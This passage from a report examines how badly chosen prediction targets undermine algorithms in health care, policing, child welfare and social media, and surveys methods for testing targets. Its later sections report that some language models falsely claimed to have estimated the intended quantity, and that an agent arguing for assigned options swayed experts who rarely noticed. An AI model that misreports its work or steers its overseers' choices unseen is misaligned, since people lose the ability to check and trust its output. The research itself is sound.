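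Human review also depends on reviewers seeing the system's output. A nurse can dismiss a false sepsis alarm, but a missed case produces no alarm to review. Nobody at Facebook or OpenAI checks each post or reply before a user sees it. Staff at both companies could object only to the system as a whole, and managers gave more weight to the metrics than to those objections.

A better target can also fail to help when people are free to ignore the system's recommendations. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended employment programmes based on how much each was likely to help the jobseeker. That target is close to the one that the care programme and the child welfare tool lacked.

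### Whose goal the target served

A target can miss the goal because somebody chose it badly, or because the organisation wants something different from what the people it affects want. Wang and colleagues give the example of police who want to issue as many speeding tickets as possible, while society wants safer roads. A model that predicts where officers will catch the most speeding drivers would serve the police but might do little for safety.

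The proxy gap from the first section can be split to separate the two problems. Let Y* be what the affected people or the public want, G what the organisation wants and Y the target. If all three use the same scale, then

E[Y* | X] − E[Y | X] = (E[Y* | X] − E[G | X]) + (E[G | X] − E[Y | X])

The difference between G and Y is a mistake by the organisation's own standards, so the organisation has a reason to correct it. The difference between Y* and G is a conflict of aims, and to resolve it the organisation may have to give up money or something else it values.

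The care programme had both problems. Even for saving money, avoidable cost would have been a better target than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that give a rough idea of how much this matters. Changing the label from total cost to avoidable cost raised the Black share of the top group by 6.9 percentage points, and changing it to chronic conditions added another 5.7.

By this estimate, slightly more than half of the difference between the first model and the last was a mistake even for a hospital that cared only about money. The rest was a mistake only if the hospital puts health above savings. The split is approximate because none of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme.

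The sepsis label was mostly a mistake, since no hospital wants an alarm that sounds after treatment has begun. The liver score's five-year limit also looks like a mistake, because NHSBT had nothing obvious to gain from ignoring later years. PSC Support and six other patient organisations pointed out in their joint response to the 2025 review that longer-term data, which the developers had lacked, were now available.

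The charities also asked NHSBT to consider quality of life, while acknowledging that it is hard to compare between diseases. Some patients wait years in such poor health that they describe themselves as existing rather than living, and some have had suicidal thoughts. NHSBT's two stated aims for the scheme concern only survival, so even a perfect prediction of lifetime benefit would leave out quality of life.

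Engagement ranking involves more conflict between the company's interests and its users'. Facebook earns money from advertisements, and people who use the site more see more of them. Activity did not fall when Facebook stopped giving points for angry reactions, but its chief executive was much less willing to accept changes that would have reduced interactions. Even so, some of the ranking error may have been against Facebook's own interests, since users who tire of a worse feed may eventually leave.

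OpenAI quickly withdrew the ChatGPT update, which suggests that such extreme flattery did not serve the company's aims. Milder flattery might, because people in the experiments on sycophancy trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. OpenAI therefore still has an incentive to keep flattery that is less obvious.

The police and child welfare cases are harder to classify. Their stated goals are public ones, but their targets partly record the agencies' own actions. A model that predicts foster care placement can look accurate because the agency keeps removing children from the same kinds of families, whether or not those removals are right.

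If the target is a mistake, good evidence may be enough to get it changed, though not always quickly. Patients warned NHSBT about the five-year limit in 2015, but reviewers did not propose replacing the score until ten years later. When aims conflict, evidence alone is less likely to work. A hospital that loses money on expensive patients will still want to identify them, even if its software supplier offers a better measure of illness. Someone may have to change what the organisation earns or is liable for, or have someone else choose the target.

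Neither remedy increases the supply of what the score is used to ration. A better liver score, for example, changes who gets each liver but not how many livers are available. Liu and colleagues note that adding resources may achieve a policy's goals better than changing who receives the existing ones.

### Similar faults in other projects

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, looked for data problems across a wider range of projects. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on countries in East and West Africa.

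The researchers define a data cascade as a chain of events in which a problem with data causes further problems later in a project. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The worst cascades went unnoticed for two or three years. Teams mostly relied on measures of how well the model fitted its data, which could not show whether the data accurately represented the world.

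Two of the projects had problems similar to those in the seven cases. One interviewee trained a model on insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims, and thought that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong. Nobody could correct them retroactively, and two reviewers might disagree about the right answer. Another team predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers disputed the locations. The team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. Following the predictions could have sent too many patrols to some areas and left poachers free to move to others.

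The 92% figure is the share of participants who reported a cascade, not the share of AI projects that fail because of bad data or the rate of badly chosen targets. The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, and participants described their own experiences. The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, came from changes in the physical world, such as wind moving a traffic camera. The kind closest to a bad target, which 43.4% reported, came from a lack of expertise in the subject and included unrepresentative data as well as doubtful labels.

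Sambasivan and colleagues call these events "compounding", but they did not measure the same error at successive stages. The accumulated effects included wasted work and discarded data, so the study does not show how often a prediction error grows. It gives good reason to think that teams often discover data problems late.

Wang and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion about one class of system, which they call predictive optimization. In these systems, an organisation uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight that were widespread and had serious consequences. The eight included COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the care programme algorithm Impact Pro.

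They list seven recurring flaws:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The target may not match the construct.
- The training data may differ from the cases the system meets in use.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- The system may perform differently for different groups.
- People may have no effective way to challenge a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

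The researchers found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They argue that such systems should count as illegitimate by default, unless the developer can show how a particular system avoids these flaws.

Of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, 34 rest on partial evidence, such as research on a similar product or the researchers' own analysis. The evidence for a mismatched target is concrete only for COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Impact Pro. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is a fair reason to ask developers for more information. But the comparison records only whether a flaw is present, not how large it is, and almost any way of making decisions would have some of these flaws.

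Doubtful targets are also a problem outside this class. PredPol does not meet the definition because it makes predictions about places, but like COMPAS, it relies on incomplete crime records.

### What the models replace

An organisation that gives up a model still has to make decisions, and the alternative may also rely on proxies. Liu and colleagues cite research on housing vouchers, which officials often hand out by category of applicant. The categories reflected a loose mixture of values, including local ties, health needs and traditional ideas about who deserves help. They were not designed around any particular housing outcome, so it would be hard to tell whether they worked.

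*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that a model can do better than people. It studies American bail decisions, in which a judge either releases a defendant before trial or keeps them in jail. In one simulation, an algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

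The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. To deal with this, Kleinberg and colleagues relied partly on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The outcomes of all the released defendants are on record. Researchers can use an algorithm to pick the ten of the lenient judge's 90 with the highest predicted risk, treat those ten as jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

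Judges may also have goals that the algorithm's target omits. A judge who cares most about violence might release several likely shoplifters and jail one dangerous person. Those choices could serve the judge's purpose well but look poor when measured by total crime. The researchers therefore checked other outcomes. In their simulations, the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities. So a greater concern for violence or racial equality does not explain why the judges did worse.

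This check is a strong reply to anyone who rejects a model merely because its label is imperfect. It does not settle whether the target was right, because it covers only goals that appear in the data, and a judge might have others, such as keeping a parent in work. It also evaluates both the judges and the algorithm on the same records used to train the algorithm. If those records miss more crime in some places than in others, the algorithm has an advantage over a judge who is trying to prevent crimes that the police never record.

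The results also come from a simulation of a model that the researchers built, so they do not show that the tools courts use are better than judges. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A simple formula that used two facts about each defendant did almost as well, although COMPAS had access to 137.

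Wang and colleagues also dispute an earlier argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy decisions need only a good prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain but does not affect it. Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem this simple. For example, they cite evidence that setting higher bail can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

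In some of the seven cases, a system with a doubtful target still compared well with earlier practice. Deaths on the liver waiting list fell in the new scheme's first two years, and PredPol's algorithm predicted reported crime better than police analysts did. A flawed target is a reason to compare a system with realistic alternatives, including a model with a better target, before deciding whether to keep it.

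### Which systems get studied

Well-known failures are not a representative sample of deployed systems. Wang and colleagues began part of their search with the first 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, then chose examples with serious consequences and enough public documentation. That is a sensible way to find important cases, but neither their examples nor the seven cases here can show how common such problems are.

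Successful systems may attract less attention. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite a study that found little or no benefit from a Wisconsin system that warned schools about pupils at risk of dropping out. Neither result by itself shows whether the system had a good target, since an advising programme can succeed because of its advisers.

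The bias can also run the other way, because some failures never become public. Obermeyer and colleagues needed rare access to the care programme's data to find the cause of the racial gap. If the owner of a similar product with the same fault does not share its data, the fault may never appear in a list of known failures.

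## How a target can be tested before and after deployment

An organisation can find a bad target itself, without waiting for outside researchers to do so. It can run some checks before training a model, others after training a few candidates, and the rest only after launch. The checks can expose different faults, but none can prove that a target is right, because the construct it stands for is usually missing from the data.

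### Questions to ask before training

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply to machine learning the methods that social scientists use to check questionnaires and tests. They treat a target variable as a measurement that depends on assumptions about the concept it is meant to measure, and they want developers to state those assumptions so that others can challenge them.

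A measurement should be reliable, meaning that repeating it under the same conditions gives similar results. Sepsis labels taken from bills may not be reliable, because two hospitals may bill differently for the same illness. But a reliable measure can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too low, so Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish seven kinds of validity. The table matches each kind to an example from the cases above.

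| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Sick people tend to have high medical bills |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct? | A five-year count leaves out most of a young patient's benefit |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Police records should match victim surveys |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid measuring something else? | Scores for child abuse should not predict cancer |
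| Predictive | Does it predict what the construct should predict? | Children with high scores should have more injuries later |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people expect of the construct? | If ratings measure good advice, trained advisers should earn higher ones |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Parties posted more attacks once comments earned more points |

A team can discuss face and content validity in a meeting, without any data. Face validity is weak evidence, because most of the targets in the seven cases looked sensible. Content validity can be more revealing. In 2015, a patient group objected to the liver score's five-year limit, three years before the scheme produced any results.

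Testing convergent and predictive validity requires a second source of data, which may share the label's fault. Recorded diagnoses, for instance, can miss illness in the same people whose spending is too low. Laboratory results are a better check because they measure patients' bodies directly, but they exist only for patients whom doctors have tested.

None of the seven kinds of test has a set threshold for passing, and none can settle a disagreement about the construct itself. If one hospital manager thinks "need" means being ill and another thinks it means being able to benefit from a nurse, they will judge the same label differently however much data they have.

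### Training on several labels

When a team has more than one plausible label, it can train a model on each and compare the people they select. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with three labels and found that the share of Black patients among those selected was nearly twice as high with one label as with another. In 2023, Jamelle Watson-Daniels and colleagues generalized the method and called it multi-target multiplicity.

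One way to test a target is to hold the number of places fixed, as a real programme would, and count the people whose selection depends on which target is used. Evaluators can then compare this count with the changes from switching between models that predict a single target almost equally well. On a health care dataset, changing the target could make more difference than changing the model.

Suppose a programme has 30 places. Two models trained on different labels each produce a list of 30 people, and 18 names appear on both. Then 24 people would get a place under one label but not the other. If two equally accurate models trained on the same label share 27 names, the choice between them affects only 6 people. In this example, the choice of label affects four times as many people as the choice of model, so the team should spend more of its time on the label.

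Comparing the lists that different labels produce takes little work and makes a team notice that it has made a choice. It does not show which list is better, and it can miss a fault that all the labels share. For example, a police force that compared recorded burglaries with recorded car thefts might get similar maps because residents of the same neighbourhoods report neither crime. A team that sees several lists before it commits to a target can also pick the one it likes and justify it afterwards.

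### A test for discriminant validity

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a formal test of whether a model predicts something it should not. The team names one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the construct, and an impermissible one, such as race. The test then compares the model's loss on each, meaning the average penalty for its errors. The null hypothesis is

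E[loss on the impermissible proxy] ≤ E[loss on a permissible proxy]

for at least one of the permissible proxies. In other words, the model predicts race at least as well as it predicts one of the things it is supposed to predict. The model passes if the data reject this hypothesis.

Coston first rescales the scores separately for each outcome, using a set of held-out cases. This turns a score meant to predict grades into a probability of good grades and also into a probability of being White. If there is only one permissible proxy, the next step is to calculate for each person i the difference

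Δᵢ = loss on the impermissible proxy − loss on the permissible proxy

and combine the differences in the Wilcoxon signed-rank statistic:

W = Σ sign(Δᵢ) · rank(|Δᵢ|)

Suppose four people have differences of 0.30, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.20. Their ranks by size, without the signs, are 4, 2, 1 and 3. Adding the ranks with their signs restored gives W = 4 + 2 − 1 + 3 = 8, out of a possible 10. The model predicts the permissible proxy better for three of the four people. But random signs would produce a W of 8 or more one time in eight, so four people are too few to reject the hypothesis.

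With several permissible proxies, the test instead ranks each person's losses and averages the impermissible proxy's rank across people. With three permissible proxies, the expected average would be 2.5 if the four losses were interchangeable. The test shuffles each person's losses many times to see how far above 2.5 the average might rise by chance.

Coston tried this test on data about American law students. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was compared with these three outcomes, it was the worst-predicted of the four for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed. When race was compared with them instead, it was the best-predicted for 91%, so the model failed.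 A second model, which Coston had trained to hide race, also failed.

Coston also tested COMPAS scores, with re-arrest as the permissible proxy. The scores did not pass the test against either being under 25 (p ≈ 1) or being Black. The result for race narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 compared with 0.025 after correcting for running two tests.

Coston stresses that a failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small. But the failures on race in the law school data and on age in the COMPAS data may have another cause. Rescaling is meant to stop the comparison from depending on how common each outcome is, and it only partly does so. In the law school data, 93% of people are White. If a model's scores contain no information, rescaling them gives everyone a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The average log loss, a standard penalty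 for wrong probabilities, is then about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so the model would fail the test even though its scores contain no information about race.

Even allowing for this, the ordinary law school model predicted race better than first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict. Its AUC, which does not depend in this way on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for grades. The result for the second model is doubtful, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than with any of the permissible proxies. The COMPAS result for age is doubtful for the same reason, since people under 25 were a minority of defendants.

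A team can reduce the problem by choosing outcomes that are about equally common. For the care programme, it could compare being among the sickest 3% of patients with being among the most expensive 3%, and treat cost as the impermissible proxy. That would test for the fault the algorithm had. A test that used race instead could easily miss it, because a model can predict cost far better than it predicts race and still underestimate the needs of Black patients.

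Passing the test is also weak evidence that the target as a whole is sound. A model that predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race may still be poor at predicting who commits crimes.

### What a disparity in the proxy reveals

A team may check its model against a proxy and find that people with the same score have the same average proxy outcome in both groups. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows that whether the team can infer anything about the construct from this result depends on the causal relationships between the variables.

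Medical spending is a proxy that the construct, illness, causes. Such a proxy counts as unbiased if spending does not depend on group among people who are equally ill. Other proxies help cause the construct. High blood pressure, for example, could serve as a proxy for a later stroke. It is unbiased if the chance of a stroke does not depend on group among people with the same blood pressure.

| Type of proxy | Groups have the same proxy outcomes at each score | Groups have different proxy outcomes at each score |
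|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, caused by the construct | Inconclusive | The construct differs too |
| Unbiased, a cause of the construct | The construct is the same | Inconclusive |
| Biased, caused by the construct | The construct probably differs | Inconclusive |

The top row is inconclusive when outcomes match, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. If doctors recorded illness almost at random, two groups' records would look alike even if their health were very different. The bottom row describes the care programme's cost label.

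When a model fits one group badly, a common repair is to add group membership as a feature or train a separate model for each group. The analysis also implies that if the label is biased, this repair brings the predictions closer to the biased label and can make them unfair with respect to the construct, even if the cruder model's predictions were not. The invented clinic in the first section had this problem.

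The method's weakness is that a team has to assume which row it is in. The team can't check whether spending depends on race among equally sick people without a measure of sickness, and that measure may also be biased. Mhasawade and colleagues also consider only a limited set of causal structures, and some of their conclusions need further assumptions that they leave for later work to define. The method is most useful for deciding which second measure to collect. For example, to check a spending label, a hospital needs a measure of illness that does not depend on who gets care.

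### Asking patients about their pain

Such a measure can also replace the label. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that dates from the 1950s. Black patients report more pain than White patients whose knees have the same grade. Either their extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale misses damage that causes pain.

Training a model on the radiologists' grades could not show which of these explanations was right, because the model would learn to miss whatever the radiologists missed. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict from the X-ray how much pain each patient reported. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), while the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

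These percentages mean that if Black patients scored 10 points worse than White patients on a pain scale, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same prediction from the network. Much of the pain that the grades don't explain therefore seems to have a visible cause in the knee. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education, and they depended on a diverse group of patients in the training data.

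Reported pain is also a proxy. People describe similar pain differently, and mood or other illnesses can affect their answers. But the network's only input was the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of those reports that related to something in the image. However, networks can often detect a patient's race from an X-ray, and could use it to predict more pain for Black patients without finding any damage. A team using this method should check that the predictions also track pain within each racial group.

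The study shows that the people a decision affects can sometimes supply a better label than the experts who usually do, and that a team can check this before launch. It did not test whether patients would do better if doctors used the new scores. The remaining 57% of the gap could come from outside the knee, from damage that X-rays do not show, or from faults in the network.

### Why good accuracy after launch proves little

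Once a system is in use, developers usually monitor its accuracy. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can stay accurate, or even appear to improve, because it is doing harm. They call such models harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. In one of their examples, fast-growing tumours may respond better to radiotherapy even though the patients have a worse outlook.

In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always given everyone radiotherapy. It introduces a model that correctly predicts patients' chances of survival under that policy, then gives radiotherapy only to those with at least a 50% chance.

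| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survival predicted by the model | 60% | 40% |
| Survival with radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Survival without radiotherapy | 55% | 10% |
| Treated after launch | Yes | No |
| Survival after launch | 60% | 10% |

Thirty more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.77 because the patients it rated as likely to die now die more often. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

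A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 10% survived. But calibration can also change because a model helped patients. If a sepsis model gives patients a 30% risk of death and doctors use that prediction to prevent half of the expected deaths, the model will look badly calibrated.

Good calibration at both times is no better as a sign of success. Let s be the score and Y the outcome. If the model is calibrated before and after launch, then

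E_before[Y | s] = s = E_after[Y | s]

Patients at each score do exactly as well as they did before deployment. If the mix of patients has also stayed the same, the model has not improved outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions.

These results follow from decision dependency and apply even when the target is the right outcome to care about, as survival is in this example. The mistake was to predict survival under the old policy when the hospital needed to know how much radiotherapy would help each patient.

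### Measuring the outcome itself

The alternative is to measure whether people are better off. Wisconsin's public schools use a system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out, so that staff can help them early. It is a useful case because its target is close to what the schools care about, so a bad proxy would be an unlikely reason if the system failed to help.

In 2023 Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data. It ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate the system's effect on graduation, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cutoffs between risk categories. These pupils are almost alike, but schools see different labels for them, so a jump in graduation rates at a cutoff would suggest that the label made a difference. The researchers found a possible increase of a few percent, but could not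 rule out that the system had no benefit.

The researchers also questioned whether the schools needed individual predictions. Dropping out depends heavily on a pupil's school and district, and they argue that directing help by those facts alone could work just as well. An accuracy test would not have revealed this possibility, because it compares the model's predictions only with the records, not with the schools' other options.

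A weak result like this one does not show which part of the system failed. Staff may have ignored the labels or had little help to offer. The comparison also covers only pupils near a cutoff, so it provides less evidence about those at the highest risk. Liu and colleagues recommend a diagram used in programme evaluation, which links an organisation's resources and activities to its short-term results and final goals. This could make weak results easier to interpret. A school that drew one before launch would know to record whether staff contacted the flagged pupils, as well as whether those pupils graduated.

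Random assignment, as in Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado, gives stronger evidence. But a trial that compares a system with no system tests the target together with everything else, including the staff and their training. To test the target alone, researchers would have to compare two versions that differ only in their labels. Among the seven cases, the 2024 experiment with social media feeds comes closest to this, because it randomly assigned people to feeds with different objectives.

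### When a language model formulates the problem

Many analysts now ask an AI system to write their models, and unless they specify a target and a training method, the system chooses both. Zhang and Coston tested how well 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle one part of this task, decision dependency. They asked the models for code to predict new reports about children, health care costs and earnings. Each time, the goal was to identify people who would do badly without an intervention, such as an investigation or job training, but the data mixed people who had received it with people who had not.

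Each request described the problem and the data columns and gave ten example rows. The researchers varied how much guidance they added and sent each version to each model 30 times for each of four datasets, for 9,240 requests in all. Two of the datasets concerned child welfare. The researchers accepted code that trained only on people who had not received the intervention, gave those people suitable weights, or included the intervention as a feature and switched it off when making predictions.

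The table shows the share of responses with acceptable code. The researchers tested six older models in August 2026 and added five newer ones available in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Guidance and models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, older models | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None, newer models | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the setting, older models | 51% | 57% | 51% |
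| Plain description of the setting, newer models | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method, older models | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method, newer models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models did nearly as well with the plain description as with full instructions. The description covered how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, but not how to train. An analyst therefore needs to realise that past decisions affected the data, but does not need to know the statistical remedy.

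Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote acceptable code in 24 of 30 child welfare responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, and the other three newer models in 3 of 90 combined. The models may have done better on the employment data because they had seen it discussed. It comes from a job training study that researchers often use to teach and test methods for this problem.

When the newer models were given no guidance, 57% of their child welfare responses mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes but included code that did not account for this. Most of these responses (63 of 86) also included a warning that the predictions did not show risk without an intervention, but someone who only ran the code would not see it. The older models were more misleading. When they were given a description of the setting, about 8% of their responses included a false claim to have estimated the intended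 quantity.

The requests without guidance never stated the intended target, so a model that was asked to predict new reports and did so followed its instructions. Such requests are probably realistic, though, because CarCorp's managers and the buyers of hospital software did not state their targets precisely either.

The test also does not assess the choice of proxy. In the health care setting, code could count as correct even if it predicted cost, the label that caused the racial gap in the care programme. Zhang and Coston acknowledge this limitation. They also did not run the code. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models they tested, graded the responses, though its grades for the newer models' code matched a human's in 104 of 105 checks.

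### Analysts who follow their agent

A human reviewer could still catch a bad target. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which experts who delegated work to an AI agent mostly did not keep the important decisions for themselves, contrary to a common assumption. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 people with experience in causal analysis to use Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

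The participants had to make four choices about the analysis and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. One choice was whether to measure the outcome as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Both options were defensible. For each choice, a coin flip that the participants did not know about decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and could not falsify data.

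According to Zhang and Coston, 92% of the analysts chose the outcome measure that their agent favoured. Across all four choices, the figure was 86%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when they explained their decisions, although 77% repeated its arguments.

Some of this agreement may be reasonable, since there is little harm in agreeing with a colleague who makes a case for one of two equally good options. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that participants switched sides in 60% of cases where they had already taken a position and the agent disagreed. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

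The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). However, predictions based only on which side the coin flips had assigned to the agent in each of the four earlier choices were correct for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

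The trial offered no clearly bad target, so it does not show that experts would follow an agent to one. The participants were also new to farming, the data were synthetic, and the researchers had told the agent to take sides. But ordinary agents also favour some choices without being told to. In a separate check without assigned sides, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs. Analysts at many organisations who use the same agent could therefore choose the same target, and a second analyst who consulted that agent would not provide an independent check.

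### Fast feedback and easy targets

People can also drift towards a poor target without an agent arguing for it. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) asked 48 people with some training in machine learning to choose a target from a survey of students during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, the construct was whether the pandemic had harmed a student's mental health, and in the other, whether it had harmed their academic performance. Participants could use any one of ten survey answers or combine two, which gave 55 possible targets.

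The software trained a model for each target a participant tried and immediately showed the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it found. Each participant used two of the software's four versions. One version gave no recommendations, and the other three recommended targets that were easy to predict, targets relevant to the construct, or targets that offered the best available combinations of the two.

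People who got no recommendations, or recommendations based on ease of prediction, chose targets that were less relevant by more than one standard deviation. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and then move towards ones with higher sensitivity, which Guo and colleagues call performance bias. Quick feedback seems to have encouraged this, since participants could immediately see whether a different target had higher sensitivity but had no such score for relevance.

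Showing a relevance score largely prevented the drift. The software calculated this score from the similarity between each target's description and the construct's. The scores agreed with students' judgements about as well as the students agreed with each other. The main result also held when the researchers used the participants' own judgements of relevance instead.

Choosing a less relevant target was not always a mistake, because even a perfectly relevant target is of little use if no model can predict it. The participants were also students who spent at most 15 minutes on each task, and no one depended on the results. Similar wording is also a limited guide to relevance, since "needs a lot of medical care" and "receives a lot of medical care" sound alike but can describe different people.
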